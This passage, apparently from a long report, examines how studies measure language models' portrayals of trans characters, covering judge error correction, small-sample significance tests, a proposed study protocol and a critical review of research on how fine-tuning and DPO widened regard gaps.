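The researchers' sampling method also makes recall look too high for rare behaviours. Suppose the judge flags 100 of a model's 972 responses, and the researchers check 10 flagged and 10 unflagged ones. They agree with eight of the flags and find one missed case, so recall in the sample is eight out of nine, or 0.89. But if the same error rates hold across all 972 responses, the judge has correctly flagged 80 cases and missed about 87, so recall is only 0.48. Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses is a sensible way to get enough positive cases, but the researchers would have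 to adjust for it before estimating how common a behaviour is.

A comparison between identity groups can still be valid despite many errors if the errors are equally common in every group. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy separately for trans and cisgender characters, which is the figure most needed here. A judge that more readily labels stories about trans people as showing suffering would create the difference the researchers were looking for.

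The human labels were uncertain too. Agreement between the two annotators was generally above 0.6, but it fell to 0.35 for negative experiences in GPT-3.5's responses, which was one of the significant results. The annotators also disagreed about whether an inspirational story had to show other characters being inspired by the trans character or only had to inspire the reader. Ungless and colleagues blame their own unclear instructions, and they recommend that future studies define more precisely what it means for a text to "focus" on something.

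They did not publish their annotation guidelines because human evaluation was not the purpose of the paper and they didn't want others to use the guidelines at scale. That worry is reasonable for instructions written for a quick check, but the guidelines were only slightly modified from the judge's prompts, which they did publish. Withholding the guidelines therefore does little to prevent misuse and mainly makes the check harder to repeat exactly. Publishing them with a warning would have been better.

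The refusal results are the most trustworthy, because refusals are easy to recognise and the judge rarely got them wrong. The results on negative experiences are good evidence that the older models treated trans characters differently, but they don't reliably show how often.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published results for the same 972 prompts on current models, or checked whether "demiman" still leads to half-human characters. In the closest large test, *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 models generate about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are far newer than those in the earlier trial but not the latest.

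Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as being nonbinary or transgender, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. The researchers measured each association with a ratio called lift:

lift = P(B given A) / P(B)

For example, if 10% of all characters worked in the arts but 29% of nonbinary characters did, the lift would be 2.9. The researchers kept only statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2 and asked 247 people in the UK whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

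All 23 models associated nonbinary characters with arts and creative jobs, with a lift of 2.9. Six models disproportionately made transgender characters single. The raters considered both associations harmful. Both are clear examples of distributional harm, because the harm comes from repeating the association across many stories, not from any one character. Neither is dehumanising, because a character who is single or works in the arts can have as rich an inner life as anyone else.

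*StereoTales* can't show whether the newer models still dwell on suffering, because it records who the characters are and not what happens to them. An unmarried trans woman with an office job would have the same profile whether she won a chess tournament or died at the end of the story. Le Jeune and colleagues write that modern models rarely produce overtly harmful text, but this is a premise of their study, not a finding.

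They also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were on a five-point scale. The models rated stereotypes about gender 0.12 points higher than people did, and stereotypes about being trans or cisgender 0.15 points higher. For age, income and several other attributes, the models gave lower ratings than people did. A newer model judge might therefore slightly overrate the harm in stories about trans people. But the human raters were ordinary UK residents, and trans raters might have agreed with the models.

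The latest version of *Unequal Voices* tested newer open models (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5) by having them play one side of an everyday conversation. Queer characters brought up discrimination and conflict over their identity more often than other characters did, even when the prompt was neutral. When the models played doctors or patients, conversations involving queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or transition. The paper compares this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which medical staff ask trans patients about their gender during visits for something unrelated.

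LGBTQ+ annotators could still recognise many of the queer characters after the identity words were removed. Based on a statistical model of their answers, an estimated 38% of Gemma 3's texts about queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's contained a clear sign of the character's identity. The study combined trans and nonbinary identities with gay and lesbian ones, so it has no separate figure for trans characters. How much the texts about queer and non-queer characters differed also depended on the task. Letters of recommendation for queer and non-queer students covered many of the same topics, so mentioning a character's identity doesn't always make it the subject of the text.

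## What significance tests on small samples can show

Suppose a team generates 20 stories about trans characters and 20 about cis characters, and finds four half-human characters, all of them trans. To judge whether the word "trans" affected this result, the team needs to know how often chance alone would produce one so uneven.

### Fisher's exact test by counting

Imagine the 40 stories as cards, four of them marked. Shuffle the cards and deal them into two piles of 20, one for each group. If the identity word makes no difference, the real result is just one of these deals. There are 91,390 ways to choose four cards out of 40, and in 4,845 of them all four come from the first pile. The probability of that is 4,845 / 91,390, or about 0.053. Fisher's exact test repeats the calculation for every way the four marked cards could split:

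| Half-human characters (trans, cis) | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4,845 | 0.053 |
| 3, 1 | 22,800 | 0.249 |
| 2, 2 | 36,100 | 0.395 |
| 1, 3 | 22,800 | 0.249 |
| 0, 4 | 4,845 | 0.053 |

The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one. Here, those splits are in the top and bottom rows, so p is 0.106, which is not significant. With a fifth half-human trans character, p would be 2 × 15,504 / 658,008, or 0.047, which is significant. The two results differ by only one story, which two careful annotators could easily label differently.

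A p-value of 0.106 doesn't show that the model treats the groups alike. Suppose it makes one in five trans characters half human, on average, and never makes a cis character half human. With 20 stories per group, the team would need at least five half-human trans characters for a significant result, and it would find that many only 37% of the time.

Fisher's test is also stricter than it needs to be. Small groups allow only a few different p-values, as simulations with two groups of 10 illustrate in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, and often none of these values is just below 0.05. If the true rate were 10% in each of two groups of 20, the test would give a false positive in only about 1% of studies, although the threshold allows 5%. Statisticians have argued about the test for some 70 years, according to *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical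 Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian calculation instead, which starts with an assumption about how likely each rate is and updates it with the data. If the calculation assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, four against none gives a 98% probability that the true rate is higher for trans characters. This is more informative than "not significant", but it depends on the starting assumption, and few people would think a 90% rate of half-human characters is as likely as a 1% rate.

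### The chi-squared test and expected counts

For most of the story test, Ungless and colleagues used the chi-squared test, which adds up the gaps between each observed count O and its expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With four half-human characters against none, the expected counts in each group are 2 half-human and 18 other characters, so

χ² = 2²/2 + 2²/2 + 2²/18 + 2²/18 ≈ 4.44

A standard curve converts this to a p-value of 0.035, so the same data that were not significant under Fisher's test now look significant. The curve is smooth, but counts change in whole numbers, and with an expected count of 2 each change is too big for the approximation to work. *Statistics decrypted* gives a common rule that researchers should switch to Fisher's test if any expected count is below 5 in a two-by-two table, or if more than a fifth are below 5 in a larger table.

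The story test came close to this limit because its comparison groups were small. Only three of the 27 identity phrases contain "cisgender", so across 36 templates, 108 of each model's 972 responses, or one ninth, were explicitly cisgender. For the expected count in that group to reach 5, the judge had to flag at least 45 of a model's responses. OLMo 2 fell short of that number on negative experiences, so the judge must have flagged fewer than 4.6% of its responses.

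### How large the differences were

A big enough sample can make a trivial difference significant. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size. When there are only two possible answers, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

and runs from 0 (no association) to 1. For GPT-3.5's focus on negative experiences, V is √(16.6 / 972), or about 0.13. The other significant chi-squared results in the story test give values from 0.11 to 0.18. By the usual rule of thumb, all of these are small.

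That label can mislead when the harm is rare. A V of about 0.13 could mean that the judge flagged 50% of responses about trans and nonbinary characters and 34% of the rest, or that it flagged 11% and 2%. In the second case, the rate for trans and nonbinary characters is more than five times as high. Researchers should therefore report the counts for each group so that readers can calculate V, the ratio and other statistics.

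### When responses share a prompt

All these calculations assume the responses are independent, but in the story test they were not, because every template appeared with all 27 phrases. Ignoring this can make a result look weaker or stronger than it is.

Suppose a team runs the 36 templates once with "trans man" and once with "man". Both versions dwell on suffering in 12 templates, only the "trans man" version does in 8, only the "man" version does in 1, and neither does in 15. A chi-squared test comparing 20 of 36 with 13 of 36 gives a p-value of 0.098, but it ignores the pairing. A story about being stranded on an island will probably involve suffering whoever the hero is, so templates where both versions give the same result provide no evidence about the effect of the identity word. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the nine templates that differ, eight of which dwell on suffering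 only in the "trans man" version. Nine fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly with probability 20/512, or 0.039, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level in the matched test but not in the unmatched one.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Kahan and Morris (2011), in *Stratified randomisation*, showed that researchers who balance the groups in a trial on some characteristic but leave it out of the analysis overstate their uncertainty and lose statistical power. In one trial discussed in *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*, the standard errors were 14 to 15% too large.

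Now suppose that two of the 36 templates produce a story about suffering for all 21 trans and nonbinary phrases and for none of the other six phrases, while the remaining templates never produce one. The count is 42 of 756 against 0 of 216, which gives χ² = 12.5 and p = 0.0004. Yet only two templates show any difference, and two differences would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The model clearly treats trans characters differently in those two templates, but the result is very little evidence of what it would do with a new one.

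The right analysis depends on what the researchers want to know. If they care only about those 36 prompts, they can rerun each one many times and treat the list as fixed. Most readers want to know about story requests in general. In that case the templates are a sample, and the number of templates matters more than the number of responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the second view, treating test questions as draws from a much larger pool. When Miller allowed for related questions, such as several about one passage, the standard error on one reading test tripled.

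Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with maths problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, but with 10 templates and 10 variants of each it was 9.2. The usual formula for the loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per template, and ρ measures how similar responses from the same template are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical results). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody seems to have estimated it for stories about trans characters. With three responses per template, the 108 cisgender responses would be equivalent to about 44 independent ones if ρ were 0.74, or about 101 if it were 0.037.

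Resampling whole templates deals with both problems. The analyst draws 36 templates at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, keeps all of each template's responses, and recalculates the difference between the groups. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for paraphrased questions, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

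Resampling templates is less reliable when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10, so 36 is probably enough. However, resampling templates doesn't help with the small number of phrases. A single unusual word such as "demiman" could account for much of a difference between "nonbinary" and "cisgender" stories. The simplest safeguard is to report the results for each phrase.

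### Error bars, and what a count of zero allows

Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a rate p in n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Bowyer and colleagues agree that evaluations need error bars but show that these intervals are unreliable on small samples. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Miller's intervals for related questions also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time on small samples.

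The check of the model judge in the story test is a good example, because people labelled only about 10 flagged responses for each model and behaviour. If they confirmed 8 of the 10, the judge's precision would be 0.8, with a standard interval from 0.55 to 1.05. Precision can't exceed 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

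The interval for the judge's precision runs from 0.49 to 0.94, so the judge could be right about nearly all its flags or only about half of them. Even if 10 out of 10 flags were confirmed, the precision could be as low as 0.72.

The standard interval fails when the observed rate is zero. If none of the 108 cisgender stories has a half-human character, p and the standard error are both 0, and the formula implies certainty that such characters never appear. Resampling has the same flaw, because every resample of those stories also contains no cases. A better method is to find the highest rate that would still give no cases in 108 stories at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)¹⁰⁸ = 0.05 gives r = 2.7%. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of stories gives 2.8%.

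The limit is higher still if responses from the same template closely resemble each other. If the 108 responses carried only as much information as 44 independent ones, it would be about 7%. A harm that affects 2% of a popular chatbot's stories would reach many people, and this part of the test could easily miss it.

### How many stories a comparison needs

Suppose a model portrays 2% of cis characters and 6% of trans characters as less than human. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 0.05 level, a team needs, in each group,

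n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.04² ≈ 373

Slightly different versions of the formula give about 375, and Fisher's test needs about 425 because it is stricter. The story test had 216 responses per model for the six "trans" and "transgender" phrases and 108 for "cisgender", so it could easily have missed a difference of this size.

Can the team save effort by running a few templates many times? Miller has a formula for this, written for two models that answer the same questions, but it works just as well for one model given two identity words:

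n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of templates, K is the number of runs of each version, δ is the difference to detect, σ² is the variation between runs of the same prompt, and ω² is how much the true difference varies between templates. If the gap is 4 points in every template, ω² is zero and 11 runs of each version of 36 templates are enough. If the whole gap comes from one template in ten, where it is 40 points, ω² is 0.0144 and the team needs at least 71 templates, however often it reruns them. Dehumanising stories may well cluster in a few prompts, such as those with robots or aliens, so adding templates is safer than adding runs.

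### Several comparisons at once

At a threshold of 0.05, a team that runs 18 independent tests on a model with no bias has a 60% chance of at least one false positive. This problem arises in the image study, where Ungless and colleagues reported four significant differences from the plain terms: text or symbols for nonbinary terms (p = 0.038), nudity for trans terms (p = 0.016), nudity for two-spirit terms (p = 0.009) and flags for queer terms (p < 0.001).

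Holm's correction is a standard way to adjust for multiple tests. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For four tests, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all four results pass.

However, those four are the results the researchers chose to report as significant. They plotted average photorealism and three yes-or-no features (nudity, symbols and flags) for six identity groups besides the plain terms. The yes-or-no features alone make 18 possible comparisons. With 18 comparisons, the first threshold is 0.0028, and the result for flags passes. The second is 0.0029, and the result for two-spirit nudity fails with a p-value of 0.009, so none of the three results other than flags passes.

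The correction over 18 is fairer, because nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers chose the four comparisons in advance. Failing it doesn't mean the nudity result is false. If all 18 tests were independent and there were no real differences, four or more would come out significant only about 1% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain them all. But the tests share a baseline, which makes several false positives together more likely than that. The nudity finding for trans terms is best treated as a promising result that needs testing on a new set of images.

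The story test gives stronger evidence. There are 15 possible comparisons, covering three behaviours in each of five models. Five of the seven significant results pass Holm's correction over all 15: negative experiences for GPT-3.5 and both Gemini models, and inspirational content for GPT-3.5 and OLMo 2. GPT-3.5's refusals (p = 0.007) and OLMo 2's negative experiences (p = 0.019) don't pass. The judge was very good at recognising refusals, but that doesn't make up for the weak evidence of a difference in GPT-3.5's refusals. This analysis doesn't correct for the shared templates. Doing so would require the individual responses.

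### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge adds another source of error. Suppose it catches 90% of dehumanising stories (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). If 2% of stories are dehumanising, it will correctly flag 1.8% of all stories and wrongly flag 4.9%, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be false. That share grows as the harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that for a violation found in 0.1% of content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags wrong.

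Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this judge flags 12% of trans stories and 6% of cis stories, the corrected rates are 8.2% and 1.2%. The correction raises the ratio between them from two to one to about seven to one.

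Applying the same correction to both groups is only right if the judge makes the same mistakes in both. Suppose the true rate is 5% in each group and the judge catches 80% of cases, but it wrongly flags 10% of harmless trans stories and only 5% of harmless cis ones. It will flag 13.5% of trans stories and 8.75% of cis stories. A single correction based on its average specificity changes these rates to 8.3% and 1.7%, which widens the gap even though the true rates are equal. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that a shared correction even favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. People therefore need to check the judge separately on trans and cis stories.

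Checking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, as in the story test, also leaves the number of missed cases very uncertain. Suppose the judge leaves 872 responses unflagged, and people check 10 of those and find one missed case. The Wilson interval for 1 in 10 runs from 2% to 40%, so the judge could have missed from 16 to 352 cases. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the unflagged responses, so most of the human checking should be done on them.

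*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, points out that when a judge flags nothing, its zero rate puts no limit on the true rate unless people label some of the data.

For rare harms, a small team may be better off without a judge. Lee and colleagues show when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people who label the same number of responses directly. By their formula, if 4% of stories are dehumanising and the judge catches 90% of them, the judge is worth using only if its specificity is above about 97%. In their test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was good enough to beat human labels alone.

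### A protocol for a small team

These calculations suggest a study that two or three people could finish in a few weeks. It would test whether one current model dehumanises trans characters more often than it does other characters.

1. Write down the main question, the comparison and the test before generating anything. The main outcome could be whether the character is partly an animal, a machine or an imaginary being when the prompt didn't ask for one. Fix the number of stories too, because a team that keeps adding stories until p falls below 0.05 will get too many false alarms.

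2. Collect 400 different story requests from real users. Run 200 of them with "trans woman" and "woman", and the other 200 with "trans man" and "man". That makes 800 stories in 400 matched pairs, enough to detect a difference between 2% and 6% nearly 80% of the time. Use the same settings and the same version of the model throughout.

3. Remove the identity words where possible, shuffle the stories, and have two trans or nonbinary annotators label all of them separately. At three minutes a story, this takes each person 40 hours. Keep both sets of labels, and decide beforehand how to settle disagreements for the main test.

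4. Compare the pairs. Suppose the annotators mark 22 of the trans stories and 9 of the others, and in three pairs they mark both. That leaves 19 pairs where only the trans story is dehumanising and 6 where only the other one is. Coin flips would be at least that uneven with probability 0.015.

5. Report the size of the difference. Here it is 5.5% against 2.25%, a gap of 3.25 points with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.7. The team can therefore say that the model does this more often to trans characters, but not whether the gap is trivial or large. If there are no cases in one group of 400, report that the rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

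6. Apply Holm's correction to every other question, such as whether the stories dwell on surgery, and publish the results that weren't significant along with those that were. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles matched, clustered and multiple comparisons.

7. If the team wants to cover more models than it can read, use a judge to sort the stories. Then have people check all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, separately for each identity. The sample has to be large. Finding no missed cases in 200 unflagged stories still allows the judge to have missed 1.5% of them, which is almost as high as the 2% rate the team is trying to measure.

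8. Read the marked stories in full and note which requests produced them. If most come from a few requests, rerun those 20 times with each identity word. This won't show how common the problem is, but it will show whether the identity word reliably triggers it there, which is what a developer needs to know to fix it.

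## Preference training and the portrayal of people who come out

Changing only the identity word in a prompt can show that a model portrays trans people differently, but not which part of its training produced the difference. To find the cause, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, gave the same prompts to 16 versions of open models from 2023, taken before and after each training stage. For three of the four base models, the full training, which was meant to make them helpful and harmless, widened the gap between the model's portrayal of gender-diverse people (the paper's term for trans, nonbinary and similar identities) and its portrayal of men and women.

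### From single words to coming-out prompts

Earlier research used much shorter texts. *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model trained on tweets filled in the last word of sentences about LGBTQIA+ people. Some completions were openly degrading, such as "The transgender is a disability". A dictionary of hurtful words flagged about 7% of the models' first choices, and Perspective API classed about 13% of the sentences as attacks on an identity.

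Both figures are rough. The dictionary lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word. Perspective flagged 13 of BERT's sentences about "the demisexual" (someone who feels sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond), but the researchers judged four of them positive or neutral. The templates may also have made hostile output more likely. People who respect trans people rarely write "the transgender" as a noun, so the prompt resembles text in which an insult is likely to follow.

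*I'm fully who I am*, which Ovalle also led, uses more natural prompts. Its dataset, TANGO, contains the misgendering test mentioned earlier and a second set of prompts in which a named person discloses a gender, such as "Sam is transgender" or "Sam came out as transgender". The researchers took the phrasing from profiles on the Nonbinary Wiki, a community website. They combined 1,520 names, 18 phrasings and 52 genders to make about 1.4 million prompts.

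The researchers ran some of these prompts on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, all long obsolete. Perspective flagged 6% of the continuations about trans and nonbinary people as toxic, compared with 2% of those about men and women. The models also produced references to genitals, as when OPT continued a sentence about a genderfluid person with "has a penis". Almost 99% of these references followed a trans or nonbinary identity, though such identities accounted for most of the prompts, but far less than 99% of them. This is the study's closest result to dehumanisation, because it resembles the objectification that many people described in Anzani and colleagues' survey.

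### Fine-tuning, preference training and the implicit reward

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on examples of good responses. The model learns by imitation, from data that doesn't label any response as bad.

The second step is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in this study, skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this step, the reference model, as a starting point.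 The change in probability then serves as an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt and y is a response. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that response, where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The exact formula has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

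The method assumes that the probability of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

These models were trained with a β of 0.1. If training makes a response 1,000 times as probable, its reward is therefore 0.1 × 6.9, or 0.69. If a rival response's probability hasn't changed, its reward is 0, and people should prefer the first response about two times in three. The reward reflects how much training raised a response's probability, so a response can have a high reward even if it is still very improbable.

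Developers can apply DPO after fine-tuning or directly to the base model. The company Contextual AI had published both versions, along with the base and fine-tuned models, for two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama. Ovalle and colleagues therefore had four versions of each of four models.

### What the regard classifier measures

For each model, the researchers combined 100 names, 50 gender terms and the 18 phrasings into 90,000 prompts. They added "and" to each prompt and generated five continuations of up to 200 tokens, or 450,000 per model. After removing the 3% that mostly repeated the prompt, they used a classifier to label the rest as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person.

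*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, a measure of how a text makes a person look, because sentiment tools score general tone and often miss this. Two such tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. "XYZ" replaces the group's name so that annotators judge the description without knowing which group it is about.

Three annotators labelled each of 360 generated sentences, and the researchers kept the 302 that a majority had labelled positive, neutral or negative. They trained the classifier on 212 of these and tested it on only 30, getting just under 80% right. With so few test sentences, its true accuracy could be from about 63% to 90%. The sentences were about men, women, and Black, white, gay and straight people, but not trans people.

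Ovalle and colleagues do not report checking the regard labels on texts about gender-diverse people. If the classifier rated texts more negatively because they contained a word like "genderqueer", it would create a gap for every version of a model. This bias is less likely to explain why the gap changes during training, because all the versions received the same prompts. The comparisons before and after training are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

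### How the gap changed

The table gives the percentage of texts with negative regard for gender-diverse people minus the percentage for men and women, in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
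| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

The gap grew most for Llama 13B, from 3.86 points to 13.06 after fine-tuning and DPO. Most of that increase came from fine-tuning, which brought the gap to 12.28. DPO, the preference training step, added less than a point, and the 95% intervals before and after it overlap. For Llama 7B, each step added about three points. For the smaller Pythia model, the gap was the same after both steps as before them.

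Applying DPO directly to the base model gave better results. Ovalle and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models. The reduction is clear for both Pythia models, but Llama 7B's gap fell only from 7.02 (interval 5.9 to 8.3) to 6.84 (6.0 to 7.9), which is no evidence of a reduction. Llama 13B's gap more than doubled. The study shows that training a model to be harmless can leave this gap wider than before, but not that preference training makes models more hostile to trans people or that skipping fine-tuning would solve the problem.

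To see why fine-tuning might have this effect, Ovalle and colleagues searched the three preference datasets for terms such as "transgender". They found 1,043 examples in a collection from Reddit, 250 in a set of conversations from Anthropic and 12 in the volunteer project OpenAssistant. In one Anthropic conversation, a user keeps asking for insults to use against trans people until the assistant supplies a list. In one OpenAssistant example, a user tells the model to play a nonbinary dolphin.

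The researchers suggest that such material is safer in preference training, where a bad response can appear as the rejected half of a pair. If developers reuse the data for fine-tuning, they keep only the chosen responses. A chosen response may only be less bad than the rejected one, but the model still learns to imitate it. This is plausible but untested, and removing those 1,305 examples and repeating the training would test it directly. The Reddit material could also have widened the gap without any hostility, since people often post about coming out when something has gone wrong.

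### Who is in the comparison

The comparison group has four terms: "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". Readers will probably assume that someone described in a prompt as "is a woman" is cis. But someone who "came out as a woman" is most likely a trans woman, and the study counts her in the comparison group. The gap therefore doesn't measure the difference between trans and cis people, and may understate it for the coming-out phrasings.

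The other 46 terms range from "transgender" to "half-boy", "gender-retired" and "neuter". English speakers use "neuter" mostly about pets, and a model could misread it as badly as GPT-3.5 seems to have misread "demiman". The paper's toxicity scores, which pool the versions trained with DPO, differ widely between terms. Perspective flagged 42.3% of the texts about "genderfluid" people, 8.1% for "nonbinary", 7.2% for "transgender", 3.2% for "woman" and 0.1% for "man". An average over all 46 terms may therefore be a poor measure of how the models portrayed people described simply as trans.

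At every stage, the models also produced more negative regard after phrases like "came out as" than after a plain "is". Ovalle and colleagues say this echoes their earlier study, but in that study the coming-out phrasings mostly led to less toxic text. The two findings are compatible if mentions of coming out lead the models to write stories of rejection. A story about a character who loses their family may contain no rude words, so it could score low on toxicity and still be labelled negative for regard.

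### "Living a lie"

Ovalle and colleagues illustrate the change with a prompt about a person named Gentle, who is "living as an out and proud bigender person". The Llama 13B base model continued with a remark about transitioning being slow but important, and the classifier gave it a 5% probability of negative regard. After DPO, the continuation was that Gentle "is living a lie" and fears being fired if the bosses find out, and the probability rose to over 90%. The second text is also inconsistent with the prompt, since someone who is out and proud has presumably stopped hiding.

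To find out what such changes had in common, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen texts about gender-diverse people. In each case, the base model's text had been neutral, and the probability of negative regard had risen by at least 75 percentage points after some form of DPO. The researchers sorted the texts into themes they identified while reading. Depending on the model, social rejection accounted for 3.8% to 31.7% of the texts, hardship for 11.1% to 26.9%, and sexual content, such as portraying the person as a sex worker, for 3.8% to 27.3%. The other themes were fear, violence and denial of the person's identity. About 20% of the texts fitted none of the six themes, so the classifier's negative score had risen sharply on some texts in which the researchers found none of these harms.

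The ranges are wide partly because the groups were small. A share of 3.8% fits one text out of 26, and it can't come from exactly 100 texts.

The selection also guaranteed that every text had got worse. Because generation is partly random, some prompts would produce a neutral text from one version and a negative text from the next even if training had changed nothing. If each version independently produced negative texts 30% of the time, 21% of prompts would change from non-negative to negative and another 21% would change back. The 100 texts illustrate what negative portrayals look like, but they can't show that training caused a shift towards tragedy. To show that, the researchers would also have to read the texts that improved, and do the same for texts about men and women.

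### Testing the rewards themselves

The researchers also tested whether DPO had rewarded stigma directly, using 15,600 sentence pairs from WinoQueer, a set of degrading statements based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name, as in "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and the same claim about cisgender people. The researchers calculated which sentence in each pair had the higher implicit reward, leaving out β because it doesn't affect the order. If the model had no preference, the gender-diverse version would have the higher reward in half the pairs.

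| Model | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.70% | 50.74% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.58% | 61.00% |
| Llama 7B | 83.45% | 77.65% |
| Llama 13B | 74.40% | 91.53% |

Only the 50.74% figure is compatible with no preference. Ovalle and colleagues point out that Llama 13B's high figure after both steps matches its wide gap in regard. The other three models don't fit that explanation, because their gaps in regard were wider after both steps than after DPO alone, but their preference for the stigmatising sentences was weaker.

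Part of the mismatch comes from the reward formula. When DPO follows fine-tuning, the reference model is the fine-tuned model, so the reward excludes the effects of fine-tuning. Llama 13B's 91.53% therefore reflects only the DPO step, which added less than one point to the model's gap in regard.

A more basic problem is that the test can't distinguish stigma from a general increase in the probability of the word "transgender". If the training data caused such an increase, the reward would rise for "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and also for "Transgender people are excellent at professional work". The paper reports no test with neutral or flattering sentences, so the high percentages may partly reflect that the models learned to mention trans people more readily. The gender-diverse side also includes sentences about "queer" and "LGBTQ" people, many of whom are cisgender.

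The evidence that these preferences came from the reference models is also weak. For the Llama models, the correlation between the reference model's leaning and the trained model's choice ranged from 0.08 to 0.21, and even the highest correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation. For Pythia, the correlations were negative or close to zero.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that some of seven open reward models favoured stereotyped answers, but that the biases differed from model to model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained models. The leading ones tended to reject stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and occupation. These opposite biases could cancel out, leaving a single bias score close to zero. The gender tests compared female, male and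 neutral wording, so they leave open whether current reward models favour degrading portrayals of trans people.

### Is negative regard dehumanising?

A negative portrayal often isn't dehumanising. Sheng and colleagues' guidelines give a negative label to someone who "behaved like a criminal in the interrogation", though a criminal is still fully human. But the half-machine scientist from the story test might get a positive label for his career. A model could therefore improve its regard scores while still generating half-human characters.

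In Gentle's story, "living a lie" could mean that Gentle's gender is a pretence, which would deny who Gentle is and repeat an old accusation that trans people are deceivers. The rest of the sentence suggests instead that Gentle hides the truth at work. On that reading the story is sad but not dehumanising, because the character has fears, a secret and a reason to keep it. Of the themes in the 100 texts, sexual content probably comes closest to dehumanisation, but that depends on whether the text reduces the person to sex. Sex workers aren't less human than anyone else, although the guidelines use an escort as an example of negative regard.

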